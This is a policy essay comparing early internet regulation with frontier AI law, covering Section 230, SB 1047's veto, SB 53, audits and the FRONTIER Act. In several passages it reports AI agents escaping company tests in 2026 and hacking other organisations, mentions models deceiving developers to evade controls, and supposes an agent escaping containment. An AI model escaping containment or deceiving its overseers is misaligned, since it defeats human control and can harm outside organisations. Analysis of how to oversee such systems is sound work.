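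Websites reacted at once, and Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate vote because it could not be sure of keeping out illegal ones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2021 that the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new criminal provision in three years. Prosecutors had been succeeding with older laws, and the government had seized Backpage, the leading site for such advertisements, a few days before FOSTA was signed. The office also reported that investigations had become harder as platforms moved abroad and the market scattered.

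Evidence about the people affected is thinner. *Erased*, a 2020 survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, found that 72 per cent of the sex workers who answered online had become less financially secure, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The online sample had only 98 self-selected people, and the survey could not separate the effects of FOSTA from those of Backpage's closure. FOSTA required a government study after three years, which was sensible by Collingridge's standards, but the study was mainly about damages and restitution. Legislators who write a review into an AI law should also ask for evidence of any harm the law itself causes.

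### Should AI get the same immunity?

At the 2023 hearing, Altman said OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection and that AI needed "a totally new approach". A month later, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the immunity (Fortune, 2025). In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a recorded vote. Ted Cruz objected, and the bill later lapsed.

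The bill may have been unnecessary. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that many courts ask whether a company materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. In a case about Roommates.com, a search system designed to filter people by sex and sexual orientation counted as a contribution, but a blank box in which users described the flatmate they wanted did not.

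A chatbot that invents a crime and attributes it to a real person seems to be creating content, since nobody else made the claim. But a chatbot that mostly retrieves and summarises web pages resembles a search engine, which courts have protected. Some scholars place AI products on a spectrum between these two cases. No court had settled the question by the end of 2023. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing a lawsuit over harm to a user, did not raise Section 230 as a defence, according to Fortune.

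Some people want a new immunity instead. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), the law professor Jess Miers argues that holding a company liable is hard to justify when it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately bypassed them. Her argument is somewhat persuasive, but "reasonable" would need a definition, and companies would want the immunity well before anyone knew which safeguards were reasonable.

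Section 230 may hardly matter for the most serious risks of frontier AI. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital's complaint is about the break-in and has little to do with publishing anyone's speech.

### Ten years without state AI laws

The optimistic lesson soon led to a bill. Thierer (2024) proposed a "learning period moratorium" on burdensome AI rules that June. At a hearing on 8 May 2025, Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, urged Congress to learn from "the dawn of the internet" (Tech Policy Press transcript). He cited a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes and called it a ten-year measure, but it originally ran for three years (R Street, *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*).

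That month the House included a moratorium in its budget bill. Tabin (2025), testifying for the National Conference of State Legislatures, quotes the central clause, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or systems. Supporters wanted consistent rules and time for Congress to write a national framework, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls the moratorium the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. The Senate version pressured states by linking the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband money.

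Axios (2025) reported that several Republicans objected that their states had useful AI laws and might lose the grants. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was worried about the moratorium's effect on state child safety and privacy laws, agreed on a shorter, five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. According to Inside Privacy, Thom Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep it, so Cruz voted to remove it. The margin therefore exaggerates the opposition. Supporters of preemption returned with new proposals in 2026.

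Calling the moratorium a learning period was misleading. Congress could have kept learning about AI during those ten years, but it would have learned much less about AI laws, because no state could have enforced one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which now provide some of the first evidence on how transparency duties work, would have been at risk. At the recent pace, a leading developer would release about 24 models in ten years.

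The tax comparison is also poor. A state that cannot tax internet access for a few years loses some revenue but can start collecting later. If it cannot act on a dangerous model, it may have no later chance to prevent the harm.

### Where the comparison helps and where it misleads

The internet's early critics and defenders mostly argued about speech and harms that built up gradually across millions of users. Some AI harms are similar, such as false claims about real people and chatbots giving teenagers dangerous advice. The record of the 1990s is a fair guide for dealing with those harms, and it suggests that legislators should be wary of granting a young industry broad immunity with no expiry date.

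The record of early internet policy is much less informative about catastrophic misuse. Winter and Bullock observe that even people who dislike nuclear power regulation would not leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. Bulletin boards in 1996 posed no comparable danger. If frontier models become as dangerous as their developers' safety frameworks assume they might, the success of light regulation for online shops is weak evidence that it would be safe for these models.

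AI companies also asked for regulation much earlier in their development than social media companies did, which gave Congress an earlier opening to act. At a Senate hearing in 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman agreed that powerful AI tools should need a licence. Durbin said at the same hearing that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Mark Zuckerberg called for governments to take a more active role in a *Washington Post* article of March 2019, fifteen years after he founded Facebook. Altman's position later changed, and at Cruz's hearing in 2025 he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

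The most useful part of the precedent may be the problem Congress set out to fix in 1995. Prodigy had tried to keep its message boards clean, and a court counted that effort against it. An AI company that records the dangers it finds in its models runs a similar risk. Legislators who want candid safety frameworks could bar plaintiffs from using good-faith testing and disclosure against a company, much as Section 230 protects good-faith removal. They could do this without adding anything like the broader immunity that defeated Zeran's lawsuit.

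## The veto of California's SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature voted to make many of the frontier developers' voluntary safety practices compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, on 29 September, partly because he thought the technology was too young. He also asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed a less strict law, SB 53. The two bills had the same author and much the same purpose, so comparing them shows what California gained by waiting.

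### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required that, before training a model, a developer secure it against theft and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for dangerous abilities and what it would do about them. It would have had to follow the protocol and publish a copy, leaving out trade secrets and anything that could endanger the public.

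The bill required the developer to test the model before release and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It prohibited the developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. The developer would also have to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill.

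The attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation. If the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also impose a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. The bill required published frameworks, compliance with them, incident reports and audits, and it allowed a limited form of corrective order, but it did not require a licence.

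### Whom it covered

The bill covered a model only if training it used more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. News coverage often mentioned only the dollar figure. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) would have had the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million.

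From 2027, a state agency would update the two computing figures every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The dollar figures would rise only with inflation. Because a model had to exceed both limits, the agency could exempt more models by raising the computing figure, but it could not extend the law to a new model that cost less than $100 million to train.

### How much of it companies had already promised

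Anthropic told legislators that the required protocols were "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic had adopted voluntarily. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments that May had already agreed to publish such frameworks and, in extreme cases, to withhold a model.

SB 1047 would mainly have changed who decided whether a risk was acceptable. Companies set the limits in their own frameworks, but under the bill a court could have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A company with a weak framework might have lost a case because its competitors had better ones. The bill's yearly audits and checks on computing customers also went beyond what most companies had promised.

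Wiener softened the bill in August after advice from the industry. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic had asked the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee for amendments to limit penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, remove a planned Frontier Model Division and drop the checks on computing customers. Wiener narrowed the penalties and removed the division, but kept the checks. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain.

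Bustamante reports that the Assembly passed the final version by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly would not have been enough.

### Too early, or aimed at the wrong models?

In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) mixed objections about when to regulate with ones about what to regulate. The distinction matters because waiting may help legislators who know too little, but those who have chosen the wrong models to regulate can amend the bill at once.

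On timing, Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and said adaptability was critical. He refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", apparently meaning a study of how AI's abilities were developing. He noted that the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies were already examining the risks.

The newness of the technology was a reasonable objection to parts of the bill. Nobody had settled what reasonable care meant for a frontier model, and judges might have had to decide after a disaster. Newness was a poor objection to the requirement for published protocols, because developers wrote those themselves and had to review them every year. Newsom did not distinguish between these duties. He also gave the bill little credit for adaptability, although it required a state agency to update the computing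 thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance annually. A trajectory analysis would have been an unreliable basis for a law, since many forecasts of AI progress have proved badly wrong.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", called for "proactive guardrails" and accepted that California might have to act alone. He also promised to work with the legislature in its next session. He thus gave the delay a purpose and a rough end date, which the British government never did, but he did not say what finding would persuade him to sign a bill.

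Newsom objected to the bill's focus on large models. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Scott Wiener summarized Newsom as complaining that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Both complaints can be right if the law should regulate AI by how it is used. A small model that helps run a power grid would then need strict rules, while a large one that answers customers' questions would not.

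But one general-purpose model can do both jobs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, nobody can control what people use it for. This is a strong reply for biological weapons and cyberattacks, since people who attempt them will ignore rules on use. Such rules make more sense for lending or hiring, where most users are businesses that a regulator can find.

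### The replies

Wiener answered the timing argument by saying that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis, and pointed to the support of the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their support shows that the concern was respectable, but it isn't evidence that these particular duties would have worked. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, answered more directly that the veto was a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats may appear quickly.

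Some critics thought the bill was already too weak. The scientist Gary Marcus told KQED's *California Blinks* that the bill's value was mainly symbolic after the amendments.

Among the opponents, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. OpenAI also wanted federal regulation, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unattractive for AI development, according to ThePrint. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* celebrated the veto for sparing open-source software. The concern about open-source software had some basis, because the bill would have required developers who published a model's weights to take reasonable care over what other people's modified copies might do.

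Later events weakened the argument about federal efforts. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, less than four months after the veto, and Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law. In September 2025, the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) gave the federal government's failure to act as a reason for a state law.

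### Were these the real reasons?

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had talked mainly about the economy. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he told a technology conference he feared a "chilling effect" and said of California's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes an interview in which he said that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". More than 125 actors, directors and musicians signed a letter supporting the bill, and an industry group released an AI-generated rock song opposing it.

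Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom would have signed a bill covering more models. He thought the veto more likely came from worry about innovation, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with his own office while the bill was going through the legislature, when Newsom could have asked for wider coverage. The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested, more kindly, that officials who could not judge the technical claims may have considered a veto the safer choice.

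Newsom's later conduct suggests that he wanted to regulate frontier AI, since he commissioned the advice and signed SB 53. It also suggests that his objection to SB 1047's scope was not decisive. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and places its main duties only on companies with large revenues. The legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. Newsom may have thought that narrow coverage mattered less when the duties were lighter, but he did not say so in his 2024 veto message.

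### What the experts added

The experts published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that June. It would be hard to accuse Newsom of choosing supporters of the bill, because one of the three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly criticised SB 1047, and one of the two main writers, Rishi Bommasani, had called for evidence-based AI policy days before the veto.

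The report takes no position on any bill and contains little trajectory analysis. It reviews existing research and notes that experts disagree about whether AI's abilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The veto's central demand was for empirical evidence, which the report interprets more broadly than Newsom seemed to. The report counts predictions and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be devastating.

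Most of the new evidence they collected pointed to greater danger. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test. In April 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Google reported that one of its models had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks. Waiting allowed legislators to read this evidence before they committed themselves, but much of it came from the companies' own publications and would probably have appeared even if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

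The experts also warned about the risks of waiting. Engineers designed the internet's basic protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, and gave security little attention. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial, and by then the chance to secure the protocols had passed. The experts concluded that early choices shape later ones and that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely".

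This is Collingridge's power problem, and it appears in a report written for a governor who had just chosen to wait. The example is better evidence about engineering than about legislation, because a law passed in 1980 might not have produced safer protocols. The experts' account of tobacco regulation also shows that an early law can be too weak. The first rule, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on cigarette packets, and weak federal regulation later displaced stronger state action.

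The experts advised against relying on training compute alone, or using general measures of a company's size, to decide what a law covers. They wanted legislators to provide ways to change both the measures and the thresholds.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener revised his new bill to follow the report more closely, according to Tech Policy Press. The resulting *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) justifies turning voluntary practice into law on the grounds that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

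| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, counting later training |
| Companies | All developers of such models | Main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety framework | Write, follow and publish | The same |
| Release | Ban if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but a public report on each new model |
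| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No such duty |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the framework must cover the use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Computing customers | Identity checks | No checks |
| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, 30 per cent for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

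SB 53 also kept protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. It added a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and a requirement that companies regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Officials must review the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

SB 53 narrowed the definition of a reportable incident more than the change in deadlines suggests. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including the escape of a model's weights or a critical failure of controls. Most of SB 53's categories apply only if someone has been killed or injured, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. When AI agents escaped from company tests in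 2026 and hacked other organisations, SB 1047 would probably have required a report within three days, but it is much less clear that SB 53 did. California therefore gave up some of the near-miss reports that would help legislators learn.

The lighter bill drew less opposition. Anthropic endorsed it, and its policy chief, Jack Clark, praised it for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates", The Hill reported. OpenAI still complained of duplication, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of 50 different state regimes, according to Industry Insider — California. These objections were mainly about which government should regulate. A year earlier, opponents had also argued that it was too soon for any government to regulate.

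### The DeepSeek test

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones on many tests. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in the report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it to be the whole cost of developing the model. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

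This dispute matters less for SB 1047 than it might seem, because the bill counted only the computing power used to train a model, at cloud prices, and ignored salaries and hardware purchases. V3 would have reached $100 million only if chips had cost about $36 an hour to rent. A court might have counted failed experiments too, but to reach $100 million they would have had to cost about 17 times as much as the final run. V3 also used only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the bill's computing threshold, and turning it into R1 took comparatively little extra training. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered either model, and it would also have been hard to enforce against a Chinese company.

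The state agency could not have corrected this, because it had no power to lower the dollar figure. Newsom was therefore right that a cheap model could fall outside the bill. But SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's V3 either, because it kept the computing limit. The experts had cited DeepSeek as a reason not to judge developers by their size, but the legislature still replaced the cost test with a revenue test.

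Missing these models may not have mattered much in 2025, because nobody had shown that they could cause the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. A high threshold may also still catch the most capable models as training gets cheaper, because leading companies can use the same methods and spend the savings on stronger models. Tests on those models would give some warning of what cheaper ones will soon be able to do, though a state with no power over the cheaper models could do little about it.

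### What the year gained and lost

California gained a better-drafted definition of the models covered. SB 53 has no fixed training-cost threshold that efficient developers can stay below, and it counts the later training that has become so important to AI's progress. The state also gained a law that a leading developer endorsed and that did not require judges to define reasonable care before anyone had agreed on standards.

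But the veto delayed developers' duties until January 2026, a year after most of SB 1047's would have begun. This was a small loss for published frameworks, because the leading companies were publishing them anyway. The loss was greater for audits, which SB 1047 would have required from 2026. SB 53 requires no audits and does not ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models. California thus passed a different and weaker law, whereas in the simplest argument for the option value of waiting, a legislature passes the same law later with better knowledge.

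The duties became lighter even though the evidence of danger had grown, so learning alone does not easily explain the change. The experts favoured outside evaluation, yet SB 53 doesn't require it. One respectable reason is that commenters on their draft said evaluators lacked agreed standards and had trouble getting access to models. Another possible reason is that Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had already vetoed a stronger bill. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

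No one can know whether SB 1047 would have made AI safer. None of the disasters it was meant to prevent happened in 2025, but that is weak evidence that the veto was right, because they would have been unlikely in any one year even if the bill's supporters were right about the risk. Companies might have moved work out of California, or courts might have struck down part of the law. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, expected the bill to become a de facto national standard, but it might instead have led Congress to preempt state laws. Incident reports from 2025 would have answered a few of these questions, but no California law required developers to write them.

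## Hardening in steps: disclosure, audits and orders

California's SB 53 could be the first of several laws or the most the state ever requires of frontier developers. Stepwise hardening is a strategy for making it the first of several. Legislators begin with duties that produce information and do little damage if mistaken, and postpone the decision on stricter duties while they gather evidence about whether those are justified.

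### What each duty teaches

| Duty | What officials learn | What a mistake costs | How easily legislators can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Which dangers the company tests for and where it sets its limits | Some paperwork, and false reassurance if the framework is poor | Easily |
| Keep to it | Little, unless someone checks | Vaguer frameworks | Fairly easily, though companies may keep the vague wording |
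| Report incidents | How safeguards fail in practice | Many trivial reports, or leaked secrets | Easily, except for the leaks |
| Submit to audit | Whether the company's claims are true | Fees, exposed secrets and misplaced trust | Less easily, because auditors will defend the work |
| Obey corrective orders | How well a remedy works | Lost sales and interrupted work if the model was safe | An order in a day, the power to issue orders only by a new law |

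These duties work better together than alone. Suppose a company promises in its framework to strengthen containment once its agents can break into well-defended computers, and its tests suggest that they can't yet. An agent then escapes from a test. Officials learn from the incident report that either the company's threshold or its tests were flawed, which they could not have learned from the framework. An auditor can find out which, and officials then know what to order the company to fix.

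Officials learn the least in advance from corrective orders, which can also do the most damage. An order that wrongly withdrew a popular model could stop work at thousands of businesses, and they would not recover the lost time even if officials lifted the order a week later. But nearly all of this harm comes from using the power to issue orders, so legislators can still create that power early if they require good evidence for each order and let companies appeal quickly.

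Each step may need a new political fight, as Karnofsky warned, but legislators can avoid some of these fights by passing one act with several duties that take effect on different dates. The strategy also assumes that danger grows slowly enough for the steps to keep up. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly while the law requires only reports, officials may learn about the problem but have no power to stop it.

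### The case for Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock make a detailed case for starting with information in their April 2026 essay *Radical Optionality*. Their call to prepare now and regulate later rests on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it.
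3. A technology this important to national security will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until transformative AI exists.

The fourth assumption is crucial because a government that could hire experts and set up secure testing within a month would have little reason to start now. The first assumption matters less than it seems to. In a shorter version of the argument that July, Bullock (2026) allowed about fifteen years and said that even a small chance of such systems would be enough.

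Most of the proposals concern information. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, from reporting requirements, which make them send it to a government agency. Publication lets academics and campaigners check a company's claims, but a confidential report can include trade secrets and security details. They think states can manage transparency requirements reasonably well, but that reporting requirements need a federal agency that can store and interpret sensitive material.

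Winter and Bullock also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. Employees usually have legal protection when they report a breach of the law, but a dangerous model may not breach any law. SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Winter and Bullock support a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect anyone at an AI company who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if no law has been broken.

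They would build the capacity to evaluate models by establishing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests them, in law and increasing its funding. Its British counterpart gets roughly ten times as much. They would also subsidise independent testers and possibly create a reserve corps of private-sector experts for emergencies. Once reporting works, they would make audits compulsory.

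### Does preparation slow innovation?

Winter and Bullock's best evidence that such measures would barely burden companies is a reporting rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send the department one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but did not object to its basic idea. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

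A duty to report test results adds little work for the leading developers, because they already run the tests and secure their models. Audits are more of a burden, and Winter and Bullock concede that they are "not quite as light-touch". The fees would still hardly matter to the largest companies. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years could pay $10 million a year for audits and increase its costs by about 0.3 per cent. Delays and leaked secrets are a more serious concern, and how serious they are depends on how much access auditors get and whether a release has to wait for them.

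### Objections from both sides

A government can understand a danger and still lack the authority to act on it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock note that a company could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning and broken no law. Even if a whistleblower had alerted an agency, the agency might have had no power to stop the release.

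They want regulators to have flexible powers, but they deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list. In their view, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed a government abusing powers meant for use against foreign adversaries and in wartime to punish a company over a contract. Their fear is reasonable, but without such powers, officials who discovered an urgent danger might have to ask Congress for a new law during a crisis.

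Agencies can also lose capacity. A reader who replied to Bullock pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence. If a president can replace an agency's leaders at will, the agency may find it harder to keep the expert staff the strategy depends on.

People who want strict regulation worry that disclosure will become the most the law requires, especially if Congress forbids states to go further. Winter and Bullock share part of this concern. Because Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, they doubt it would repeal a broad preemption clause or soon add rules of its own. They think Congress should displace state transparency rules only if it enacts federal ones in the same bill. This is much better than replacing state law with nothing, but a weak federal rule could still remain the maximum for many years.

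People who want little regulation have the opposite worry, that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that powers to gather information are hard to abuse. The second answer is convincing for whistleblower protection but less so for audits. Once an auditor can call a company's safeguards inadequate, somebody has to define "adequate", and that definition becomes a safety standard. Supporters of stepwise hardening should welcome this if the evidence justifies the standard. The danger is that duties become stricter through routine, without anyone asking whether the evidence justifies them.

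Winter and Bullock propose regulating once it is clear that a risk is intolerable, but they do not say what would make it clear. A government following their proposal could therefore go on preparing indefinitely, as Britain's ministers could.

### Outside audit reaches Congress

Outside audits, once rare, became a subject of national politics in 2026. That spring the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a frontier AI law that differed from California's and New York's mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

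The draft would have required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI to check whether the company followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* adds that CAISI would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and could have paid technical experts more than normal government salaries. The draft combined new duties with much of the preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend. Its whistleblower protection was narrower than the protection they recommend, because it covered only people who reported breaches of federal AI law.

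In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how AI models are developed, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the current floor "into a federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). He had a point, because a leading developer releases about seven models in three years, and states could not have responded to a new danger in how companies built them. But the draft was very different from the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal safety duties in return, and the draft's audits went further than anything in SB 53.

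### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, just after OpenAI's agent escaped from a test. Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, called the escape the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

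The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, would place stricter requirements on larger companies. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate, with a report at least every six months.

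The incident rule is stronger than SB 53's in that it covers any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It would probably have covered the escapes that summer. However, the size rules leave a gap, because a laboratory that spent billions on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would not count as large and so would not need a framework or an audit.

The duties would also begin at different times. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, officials would have until the end of June to write rules for frameworks and auditors and to set up a reporting system. Large developers would need their frameworks and compliance auditors by January 2028. The largest developers would have to arrange an adequacy assessment within a year of the first licence to an organisation able to take on a client, so if that licence came in July 2027, they would have until July 2028.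 Tying the deadline to licensing avoids the European Union's mistake of setting a date for detailed duties before the standards were ready. But if no organisation earned a licence, the assessment duty would never begin, which gives its opponents a reason to obstruct licensing.

Companies would choose and pay their own auditors, so the bill includes rules to keep the auditors honest. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the auditor had reported the weakness and the company had failed to make the recommended correction. This would give auditors a strong reason to report problems. It might also lead them to recommend too many safeguards, since they could lose their licences over a missing one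 and the company would pay for any that were unnecessary.

An assessor's hardest task would be deciding what counts as adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate this for a frontier model. FAI, a think tank, distinguishes checking that a company follows its chosen framework from judging whether its safety practices are sufficient. Auditors can do the first now, but the second requires nearly as much knowledge as a licensing law would, although the first few reports might show whether assessors can agree.

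The bill would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Winter and Bullock left out this kind of emergency power because it could be abused, and the bill would carry the same risk.

The sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, explains that the clause displaces state law on three functions instead of on model development in general. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists these as risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and notes that states would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. This is close to the matched preemption that Winter and Bullock favour. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*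 (2026), ARI welcomed the improvement but still wanted critical changes.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and others on the day it was introduced. In November, Trahan proposed revisions that included corrective orders, which would extend the bill from checking companies' safeguards to ordering changes to them. There was also a rival outline, the SAFE AI Act. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

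### The White House Accord

Meanwhile, the White House had reached its own agreement with the industry. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls on their models, staff with the authority to monitor them, independent outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, was not among the six.

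President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The same day, Senate opponents blocked an AI safety bill.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the administration's AI task force began work in mid-October and told companies to report incidents. The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to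 ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing.

The order of these dates is a little awkward because the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who helped write the standards in January would later be checking their own work.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | "Large" and "very large" frontier developers | The six signatories |
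| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the framework, and its adequacy | Compliance for all of them, adequacy only for the very large | Broadly worded requirements |
| Who may do it | Licensed organisations | Any competent independent auditor for compliance, licensed organisations for adequacy | No licensing system |
| Who reviews the results | CAISI | The Commerce Department, and the public for redacted compliance audits | An independent board committee |
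| Highest penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day | None |

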